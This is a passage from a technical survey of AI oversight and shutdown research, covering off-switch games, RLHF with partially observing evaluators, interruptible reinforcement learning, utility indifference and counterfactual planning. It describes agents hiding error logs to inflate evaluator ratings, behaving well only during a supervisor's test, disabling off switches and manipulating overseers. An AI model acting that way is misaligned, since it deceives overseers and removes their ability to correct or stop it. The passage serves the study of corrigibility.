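| The reviewer approves everything | Starts A without asking | 2 | 2 |

The agent in the last row has an accurate estimate but still earns the least, because it rules out any benefit from review before comparing anything. When the error rate is above 0.23, the agent that trusts the reviewer completely earns even less.

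A third mistake comes from the planning methods described earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human in their game is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U in another way, it might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide. Suppose a first step removes the reviewer without committing the agent to any action. QMDP assumes the hidden state will be known by then, so it assigns A a value of 6 after that step, compared with 6 − 10e under review. An agent using QMDP would then prefer to avoid even a very good reviewer, because it is counting on information it will never receive.

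### An overseer who sees different facts

The reviewer in the project example makes mistakes at random. A careful human can also choose wrongly because they lack a fact the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the three options of the original game but gives the human and the AI separate observations, so each may know only part of the state.

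Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows only the version and the AI knows only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

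| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human allows it. The expected payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best joint policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0. This yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

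| Who decides | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.5 |
| The human alone, because the AI always defers | 1 |
| The AI for legacy code, the human for modern code | 1.75 |
| Someone who knows both facts | 2 |

An AI that assumed its overseer knew everything would value deferring at 2, the hindsight value. It would always defer, but would receive only 1. The mistake is clearest when the AI has legacy code. It expects 1.5 from deferring because it assumes the human will allow the code exactly when it is compatible. But the human refuses the code where it would work and allows it where it would fail, so deferring is worth −0.5, while running the code without asking is worth 1.

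Under the best joint policy, a human who knows the policy can infer from the AI's choice to defer that the code is modern. Stating the type of code openly would work better. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. In this example, one message with two possible values is enough, and always deferring then yields the full 2.

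"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves a general result about when an AI should defer to a human. One side's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state to what the other side has observed. There is an optimal policy in which the AI always defers if its own observations are redundant, and one in which it never defers if the human's are. The better-informed side needs to know everything relevant that the other side knows, but not the whole state. The original off-switch game is a special case, because the AI there has no private information.

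Between these two extremes, a better-informed human doesn't necessarily receive more requests. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code for 1.0 and 2.0 | Code for 1.1 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only whether the version starts with 1 or 2, the best policy is for the AI to always defer and the human to allow the code only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then 1. If the human can see the full version number, always deferring yields 7/6, but running the first type of code without asking and deferring only on the second yields 4/3. The improvement comes from version 1.0, where a human who was always asked would refuse all code to avoid the loss of 5 and so miss the gain of 1. Giving the human more information therefore raises the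 payoff and reduces the number of requests.

Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less, as can letting it send more messages when it still can't communicate everything. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing one extra message changes the AI from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. These games prove that such cases are possible, but not how often they arise in practice.

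In all these games, more information for either side can't lower the payoff of the best joint policy. But if the human decides only from their own observation, without considering what the AI's request reveals, extra information can lower the payoff. An AI that controlled what such a human saw might therefore gain by showing less. Garber and colleagues consider this model of people more realistic, citing experiments in which players who can't coordinate beforehand think only one or two steps into each other's reasoning.

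The results assume that the human and the AI have the same payoffs and know the rules of the game, that the human is rational, that the human's feedback is free, and that the game lasts one round. The assumption of shared payoffs matters most to whether the AI should be allowed to act alone, because an optimal policy is good for the human only if the payoffs describe what the human wants. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of the human's preferences, and that an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it could then do harm. Because the model assumes free feedback and a single round, it also leaves out the reviewer's time and the effect of one answer on later requests.

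### Evaluators who overrate what they can't see

In both games, the AI works out its best action from a correct model of the human. Developers instead train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of runs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluators see only part of each run.

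Their evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rating reflects the average return under that belief. Let G be the true return of a run and G_obs the return that the evaluator attributes to it. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited data produces an agent that maximises the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than a reference policy and causes more overestimation. It shows overjustification if it causes less underestimation than the reference but earns less true reward. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first must show at least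 one of these faults relative to the second.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that hides error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the human would rather know about it.

If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The table uses two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks a hidden failure has a probability of 0.5. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that probability at 0.9.

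| Policy | True value, first setting | Apparent value, first setting | True value, second setting | Apparent value, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the agent learns to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation, because the evaluator partly believes that an empty log means the agent never tried. Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator assigned a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure.

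Making the overseer more suspicious doesn't always help. In the second setting, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping produces the same log as a hidden failure. The agent instead attempts another installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the overseer than a log that could be hiding one. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

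The error comes from the evaluator's mistaken belief about what the agent does. An ideal evaluator who knew the agent's policy would have accurate beliefs on average, so the policy's apparent value would equal its true value. If the evaluator in the first setting knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid errors, they would know from a silent log that the installation had failed, and the policy's apparent value would fall from 4.5 to 3.

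The simulation check described earlier wouldn't reveal this problem if the simulator scored runs with the learned reward. The hidden-error policy would earn 4.5 in simulation, as predicted, even though it is worth only 3 to the human. Someone has to inspect the computer itself, at least for a sample of runs, to find the difference.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the learned reward by modeling the evaluator's beliefs. In four test cases with simulated evaluators, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because the feedback fit several reward functions and the method happened to choose a suitable one. In the fourth case, the evaluator saw the same log after a successful installation whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the method could not infer from the ratings how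 much each kind of success was worth.

The correction requires someone to specify the evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider this unrealistic and propose describing beliefs through a set of features instead. In their example, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the training system had information about what the evaluators believed, it could treat their approval as a reward for grasping.

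In their model, an evaluator's rating of observation o is

G(o) = Σ (believed strength of feature ω in o) × (value of feature ω),

where the sum runs over the features. Suppose an evaluator cares about whether the robot grasps the ball and whether it damages the ball. They rate a run at 5 if they believe it shows a grasp without damage, and at 2 if they believe it shows both. The system can infer that a grasp is worth 5 and damage −3. If the evaluator believed that every grasp caused damage, the ratings would reveal only the sum of 2, and the system could not tell whether a gentler grasp would be better.

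Lang and Forré prove that no such ambiguity remains if the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all observations, cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the system doesn't need to know the evaluator's exact features. It can use its own model, as long as that model can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows and also leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical and doesn't test whether such a model would match real people's beliefs.

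### Learning how reliable an overseer is

An agent may have a reasonable model of its reviewer's mistakes without knowing how often they happen. Suppose, in the project example, that the reviewer's error rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. Each project's value falls linearly with the error rate, so for a single proposal only the average rate of 0.2 matters, and the agent should propose A, which is worth 4. If the agent could learn the rate first, it would propose B when the rate is 0.05, for a value of 6.7, and A when it is 0.35, for a value of 2.5. These average 4.6, so knowing the error rate is worth up to 0.6.

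The agent can estimate the reviewer's error rate from past verdicts using Bayes' rule. One correct verdict raises the probability that the reviewer is the careful one from 0.5 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.65) = 0.59. After three correct verdicts the probability is 0.76, the expected error rate is just below 0.125, and B becomes the better proposal. A wrong verdict is much stronger evidence. If the first verdict is wrong, the agent needs nine correct ones before it should propose B. This assumes that the agent finds out whether each verdict was right, which is difficult after a refusal because nobody sees how the project would have gone.

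Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, build this kind of learning into a POMDP. Their agent receives suggestions about what to do next from a suggester whose reliability it doesn't know. The probability that the suggester recommends action σ in state s is proportional to

exp( λ Q(s, σ) ),

where Q(s, σ) is the value of that action and λ measures reliability. At λ = 0 the suggestions are random, and at high values the suggester nearly always recommends the best action. For a choice between acting and stopping, this is the formula for the error-prone human in the off-switch game, with λ = 1/β.

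The agent treats λ as part of the hidden state and updates its beliefs about λ and the world together. For example, suppose the agent knows the state, and its three possible actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. A suggester with λ = 1 recommends them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the agent thinks λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a recommendation of the best action raises the probability of λ = 1 to 0.67, and a recommendation of the worst lowers it to 0.21. When the agent doesn't know the state, a surprising suggestion can mean either that the suggester is unreliable or that the agent is wrong about the world, so the agent revises both beliefs.

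The experiments used simulated suggesters. The table gives the average reward in a version of RockSample, the rock-collecting problem, when the agent received a suggestion at every step.

| Agent | Suggester with λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no suggestions | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Takes no account of reliability | 12.4 | 21.1 | 27.6 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 27.9 |
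| Learns λ from five possible values | 23.6 | 26.3 | 27.8 |

Overrating an unreliable suggester was worse than having none. The agent that assumed λ = 5 earned 15.0 with the least reliable suggester, compared with 21.6 without suggestions. The learning agent did nearly as well in each column as an agent that knew the true λ, and even the least reliable suggester helped it.

In a second set of tests, the agent received a suggestion only if it asked. One task was to catch a moving target, which could get away while the agent stood still to ask. When the suggester answered at random, the agent that assumed λ = 5 asked almost 22 times per trial and scored −15.0. The learning agent asked about once every three trials and scored −11.3, slightly worse than the −10.8 scored by an agent that never asked.

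Learning failed in another version of RockSample, where each request carried a penalty of 1. The learning agent never asked for a suggestion, even when the suggester was excellent. Under its initial belief, a first request did not seem worth the penalty, and without an answer it got no evidence that could change that belief. An agent that assumed λ = 5 earned 11.8 with the best suggester, compared with 10.2 without suggestions, so the learner lost up to 1.6 points per trial by never asking. Similarly, the tiger agent keeps waiting because QMDP places no value on gathering information.

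An overseer's reliability can also change, for example through fatigue. Asmar and Kochenderfer let the agent assume a 5% chance at each step that the suggester has switched to another level. This agent recovered faster when the suggestions became worse. But the assumption also pulls the agent's belief back towards treating all levels as equally likely, so it forgets what it has learned. With the random suggester, it returned to ask almost six times per trial and scored −12.6.

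A single reliability number represents every mistake as noise around the right answer. But the human in the file-deletion example makes a consistent mistake on version 1.0, where they always refuse working legacy code. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested one suggester that didn't fit their formula, a sensor that gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls. The learning agent still improved from −10.8 to about −7.4. That suggester's advice was incomplete but pointed the right way, so the test doesn't show how the agent would cope with an overseer who is consistently wrong about one kind of case.

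## Deciding when to ask a human and planning for interruption

Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent learned how much to trust a suggester that did not adapt to the agent's behavior. A human overseer can adapt, for example by paying less attention to an agent that rarely asks for help. Whether asking is worthwhile then depends on how the human responds to requests, and the timing of those requests affects how closely the human watches.

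### Asking over many steps

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a long task. It adds a control layer to a trained agent whose policy stays fixed. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the control layer chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
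|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or stop the agent |

The human can't override an agent that plays, so safety depends on whether the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the agent's incentives to ask.

Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the human doesn't lose by it. The guarantee needs two conditions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives, so that when one player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The two values then have the form

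V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H),

V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI),

where π_AI and π_H are the two policies. The other condition is the ask-burden assumption, which requires that U_H doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking. In other words, the human gets no separate benefit from the requests themselves. A supervisor who learns the job by answering questions might not fit this assumption.

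If the agent gains by playing, Φ must have risen, because U_AI depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed. The human gains the same rise in Φ plus the change in U_H, which can't be negative under the ask-burden assumption.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use

reward = −λ × [unsafe action] − c_ask × [agent asks] − c_over × [human oversees],

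where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. They prove that if some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, then the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, because neither player can reduce the burden alone and stay safe. If the players' rewards also contain private parts of size up to κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This limit can be loose. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is 40.

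The main guarantee compares playing with asking while the human's policy stays the same, so it doesn't rule out both players being badly off. Suppose a single proposed action is unsafe with probability 0.2, an unsafe action has a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing each have a penalty of 0.1. If the human always replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the shared rewards are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
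|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −10 | −10.1 |
| Agent asks | −10.1 | −0.2 |

If the human trusts, the agent gains 0.1 by playing, and the human gains 0.1 too, as the theorem requires. Both would gain 9.8 if the agent switched to asking and the human to overseeing, but neither gains by switching alone. Two players who learn separately could therefore settle on never asking and never overseeing.

This didn't happen in the experiments. In one, the agent's fixed policy crossed a grid by a route that later filled with lava. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a random safe move. At the start of training, the players asked and oversaw about half the time, which gave them many chances to discover that the combination worked. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training rounds, and the players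 ended up asking and overseeing on 28.2% of steps.

The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade but doesn't specify the amount or whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned separately, one playing the agent and the other the human. On 30 scenarios kept out of training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. In risky states, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe states, those rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

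No people took part, and in these scenarios asking combined with oversight always prevented the harm. The result shows that two learners can coordinate on when to use oversight, but it doesn't show how an agent should ask when the reviewer may approve a bad action.

### When a request has to carry information

Both players in the Oversight Game see the same state, but *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each player private information. The agent knows how good its proposed action is, and the human knows how much each possible outcome matters. The game is a "contextual bandit", meaning that an action affects the reward in its own round but not the physical situation in later rounds. This makes a single round simple enough to solve exactly.

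In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the operator can't see the readings. The grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. She thinks a collapse has probability 0.3, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking has a penalty of 100, and stopping the robot gives 0 with no further penalty.

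If the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence about the shelf, she still values the grasp at 49 after the robot asks, so she lets the robot go ahead. A robot that foresees this has no reason to ask, so it carries out the grasp even when it knows the shelf will collapse.

Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a dangerous shelf. The operator can then infer from a request that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. Her average payoff rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271. Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example also relied on the human drawing a conclusion from the request.

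The robot also has to consider whether this operator would ever stop it. In the example, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the operator being someone who would never want to stop the grasp, in which case asking her would only waste 100. Averaged over both kinds of operator, the shared understanding adds 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that the operator would stop a dangerous grasp is above 100/840, or about 0.12. This threshold doesn't depend on how common dangerous shelves are, because the operator learns of the danger from the request.

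An operator who ignores what a request means will intervene only if she already puts the probability of a collapse above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Tong uses the term "slab" of avoidable harm for the region where asking would help but the operator's prior belief is too low for her to intervene.

Repeated rounds can correct the operator's belief in two ways. First, the operator can learn from accidents. On a dangerous shelf, 90% of grasps drop the item or topple the stack, which never happens on a sound shelf, so the operator learns the truth after about 1.1 grasps on average, though a request may have been able to prevent the accident. Second, the robot can ask even though the operator will ignore the first request. Tong assumes that the operator takes that request into account from the next round on. The robot then incurs the penalty for asking in the first round without preventing the harm,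 so the threshold for asking rises to 0.12/γ, or about 0.125 at a discount factor of 0.95. Tong compares this policy only with never asking, and leaves open how to combine requests with learning from accidents.

### Waiting for an answer nobody has promised

An agent that expects to learn the answer anyway may wait instead of asking, as the tiger agent does when it has a free wait action. This can happen even if each step of waiting carries a small penalty.

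Suppose an agent needs to know which of two formats a manager wants. Finished work in the right format is worth 1, and the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 0.02 for each step of waiting. With no discounting, QMDP values asking at 0.9 and waiting at 0.98, so the agent waits for as long as the manager says nothing. After five steps, the total penalty for waiting equals the penalty for asking, and after 50 steps it equals the full value of the work.

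Waiting can be sensible if people often volunteer the answer. If the manager mentions the format with probability r at each step, the agent waits 1/r steps on average and loses 0.02/r, which is less than 0.1 only if r is above 0.2. QMDP in effect assumes that r is 1. A designer can estimate r from records of how often people volunteer information, and can also program the agent to ask after a fixed number of steps without an answer.

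### Learning algorithms that ignore interruption

A supervisor may step in without waiting for a request. Reinforcement-learning agents can respond very differently to this, even if they have the same reward and never receive an explicit model of the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study these responses with an extension of the MDP called a modified-action MDP. It adds a function

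P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a really happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is just the probability with which the policy chooses a. The new function can depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it continue.

Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, they move Q(s, a) towards r + γ × (value of s′). They differ in how they value s′.

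| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Response to interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the highest Q of any action there | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | By the Q of an action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the Q of the action that really happens there | Plans around future interruptions, but ignores one at the current step |
| Evolution strategies | Doesn't value states; compares the total reward of whole policies | Takes all interruptions into account |

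Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without interruptions. The proof requires every action to be carried out infinitely often in every state. If a supervisor always blocks some action, this condition fails and the agent can't learn that action's value. For Empirical Sarsa, they prove convergence only if its equations have a solution, and they give an example where no solution exists.

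Earlier researchers had suggested that whether an algorithm ignores interruption depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or about another one ("off-policy"). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but ignores interruption just as Q-learning does.

An agent that takes interruption into account can avoid it in two ways. It can move to situations with less supervision, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the supervisor sees nothing wrong. Empirical Sarsa gives the agent an incentive to do only the first, while evolution strategies give it an incentive to do both.

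The main experiment shows all these responses. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the place it didn't choose. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

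Every one of 100 training runs per algorithm ended with the policy shown here. The average rewards follow from the payoffs, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Attempted behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
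| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The Q-learning agent values its own policy at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 because it assumes that nobody will step in, but it earns −2.6. More training doesn't correct the error, because the algorithm attributes the loss of 3 to aborting, the action actually taken, rather than to the attempt to exploit the flaw.

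Langlois and Everitt argue that this agent may still be preferable, because its failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well during the test and exploits the flaw afterwards, which earned more reward than doing the task as intended would have.

They also tested the algorithms on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm failed one of the two tasks because it treated a supervisor's intervention the same way as the agent's own loss of control.

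A designer can sometimes separate the two. If the whisky agent records the move it chose instead of the move that happened, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change to an action depends solely on what the policy would do in the current state. In the simulation test, the change also depends on what the policy would do elsewhere.

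### Assuming on purpose that the button won't matter

Some designers want an agent to plan as if nobody will interrupt it. An agent that expects to do useful work has a reason to prevent people from stopping it, and this assumption removes that reason. But it also removes reasons for the agent to account for a possible interruption in its other decisions.

Suppose an agent will produce work worth 100 tomorrow unless people press its stop button tonight, which has probability 0.5. It considers three separate options, each compared with doing nothing:

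| Option | Gain with the true probability | Gain if the agent assumes no stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the button, at a cost of 5 | +45 | −5 |
| Take a bet that pays 1 if there is no stop and loses 50 if there is | −24.5 | +1 |
| Prepare notes for a replacement, which cost 2 and are worth 30 after a stop | +13 | −2 |

The assumption makes the agent leave the button alone, as its designers want. But it also makes the agent accept a bet with an average loss of 24.5, and it gives the agent no reason to prepare the notes.

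Armstrong's proposal of 2010, utility indifference, gets this behaviour without giving the agent a false belief. Soares and colleagues analysed a version of it in 2015. The agent has a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action a:

θ(a) = E[ U_N | no press, a ] − E[ U_S | press, a ].

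Let p be the probability of a press. The agent's expected utility is then

(1 − p) E[ U_N | no press, a ] + p ( E[ U_S | press, a ] + θ(a) ) = E[ U_N | no press, a ].

The probability p drops out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. But this also makes the agent rank its actions only by their outcomes when nobody presses the button. It still takes the bet even though it knows that a press has probability 0.5, because the compensation cancels the loss of 50.

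This version can also give the agent a reason to cause a press. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.5 and is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent could build a device that presses the button whenever the project fails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the project succeeded, so the score E[ U_N | no press, a ] would rise from 50 to 100, although the device doesn't make success more likely.

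The remedy is to treat the button's position as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues did with a model's own actions. The agent evaluates do(no press) instead of conditioning on nobody pressing the button, so the score stays at 50 with or without the device. The agent still takes the bad bet because it considers only worlds without a press.

### Leaving the stop mechanism out of the plan

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) keeps the agent's goal but changes the model it plans with. The agent learns from the real world, where pressing a stop button makes it inactive. It plans in a separate "planning world", where people can press the button but the agent keeps running. The real agent then takes the action that is best in the planning world, unless the stop mechanism has already triggered.

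Holtman adds two automatic stops. One triggers after a set number of steps. The other triggers when the agent's expected reward goes above a limit, which could mean its power has suddenly grown. The planning world leaves out the effects of both.

Holtman's agent handles the bet differently from an agent with utility indifference. It can learn the true probability that someone will press the button, so it rejects the bet if the outcome depends on the press. But it wrongly assumes that it will finish tomorrow's work even after a press, so it accepts the bet if the outcome depends on finishing, and it doesn't prepare the notes.

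An agent that knows the true probability of a button press can still have other reasons to control the button. If a press has a 50% chance of happening and would make the agent lose 50, preventing it is worth 25. Holtman discusses such indirect incentives using the example of a paperclip-making agent that might threaten people to get their help. The agent might block access to the button first if that would make the threat more effective. It has no such incentive if it predicts that people will always reach the button in time. If the plan is very likely to work, the limit on expected reward may stop the agent before it begins, but Holtman acknowledges that neither safeguard is certain to work.

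Holtman disputes the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would remove the button because it prevents the agent from getting more reward. Holtman argues that the agent in the planning world and the agent in the real world are different agents. Only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward, and the button has no effect there. The real agent just carries out the chosen actions.

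This reply deals with the direct incentive, but the agent could still damage the button for other reasons. Holtman lists other goals, errors in the learned model and random exploration, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms because no single one can reduce the risk to zero.

### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent into two subagents. One pursues the normal goal u₁ and the other pursues a shutdown goal u₂:

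subagent 1 maximises E[ u₁ | do(no press), observations ],

subagent 2 maximises E[ u₂ | do(press), observations ].

Each subagent can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action, so the two have to negotiate. An obvious deal gives subagent 1 control if nobody presses the button and subagent 2 control if someone does. Both accept because each gives up control only in a case it treats as impossible. The whole agent then works normally until someone presses the button, then shuts down.

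Neither subagent sees any benefit in influencing the button, because each treats the button's position as fixed. Both want an accurate reading of that position, since each expects the reading to favour its own goal. The proposal is also meant to cover machines the agent builds. With utility indifference, an agent has no reason to make such machines obey the button, because it ranks its actions only by what happens without a press. Under this proposal, subagent 2 insists that the machines shut down after a press, and subagent 1 has no reason to object.

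The main objection is again that anyone with an accurate model could win money from the agent by betting against it. Both subagents treat the button as unrelated to what people do, so the whole agent would bet that a person's decision to press the button has no effect on the button. Wentworth replies that some inefficiency may be acceptable in an agent that allows correction. He suggests adding a third subagent that has the original model and cares only about winning bets against the other two. This could correct the agent's odds, but he leaves open whether it would also restore the agent's incentive to influence the button.

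A different problem is that subagent 2 will veto everything if the default action is to do nothing and it prefers no other action. The designer therefore has to choose a shutdown goal that ranks some ordinary work at least slightly above doing nothing, and a default that is safe if the negotiations fail.

Extending the design to many steps requires a subagent for each step at which the button could first be pressed. A subagent certain of a press at step 2 might veto an investment that loses 1 now and gains 10 at every later step. Wentworth answers that this depends on the shutdown goal, which need not count the initial loss as a loss. He accepts that the design still makes each subagent badly wrong about the probability of a press at almost every step.

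### Why no design can have both properties

The bad bets aren't just a flaw in these particular designs. An impossibility argument shows that no agent with consistent preferences can always meet two conditions that both seem reasonable:

- Indifference: if one action has higher expected utility than another both when someone presses the button and when nobody does, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the probability of a press.
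- Sane bets: if two actions lead to the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

To see why, suppose an agent must send its overseers either a calm report or an alarming one. They press the button with probability 0.1 after a calm report and 0.9 after an alarming one. The agent must also bet on whether they will press it. A correct bet earns a reward of 1, and betting on the more likely outcome carries a penalty of 0.1.

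| Report and bet | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, bet on no press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Calm, bet on a press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Alarming, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alarming, bet on no press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The sane-bets condition requires the agent to bet on the more likely outcome after either report. The indifference condition requires it to switch reports to save the fee, because for either bet the other report yields 0.1 more whether or not anyone presses the button. Each option is therefore worse than another, and these preferences form a cycle through all four options.

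An agent with utility indifference considers only the case where nobody presses the button. It sends the alarming report and bets that nobody will press, which scores 1 in that case but only 0.1 on average. Holtman's agent uses the true probabilities here and gets 0.8, but it isn't indifferent to the button. Once it has bet that nobody will press the button, it has a reason to prefer the calm report.

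A designer may not want sane bets in every case. Suppose two plans both make it almost impossible that the shutdown button is pressed, one by doing good work and the other by manipulating the overseers into never wanting to press it. If the manipulative plan has higher expected utility, the sane-bets condition requires the agent to choose it. The argument doesn't depend on either condition fully defining safe behaviour, and it allows a design that breaks one of them only in limited and harmless ways. For an agent that assumes it won't be stopped, the designer could limit the size of its bets and have people, rather than the agent, prepare for a shutdown.

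## Testing whether a language-model agent overrates its prospects

The agents in the previous section plan by explicit formulas, so a designer can calculate how far each one misjudges an interruption. A language model has no such formula, and any plan it writes out may not match the process that produces its actions. A tester can instead ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, let it do the task, and compare the estimate with the result.

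An agent's estimate of its chance of success before a task shows whether it would take on work it can't do. An estimate during the task shows whether it could stop or call for help in time, and one afterwards shows whether it can check its own work. Comparing these estimates with actual results reveals overconfidence but not its cause. To look for the cause, the tester also has to vary whether a decisive fact is hidden, whether the agent can check it, and how much effort checking takes.

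### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates are calibrated if, for example, it completes about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. They discriminate if the tasks it completes get higher estimates than the tasks it fails. Suppose an agent gives estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 to two tasks it completes, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 to three it fails. Its average estimate is 0.76 and its success rate is 0.4, so it is overconfident by 0.36.

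The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random estimates score 0.5 on average and perfect ones score 1. In the example, the two successes and three failures form six pairs. The success with an estimate of 0.9 ranks above all three failures, and the one with 0.7 ranks above only one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

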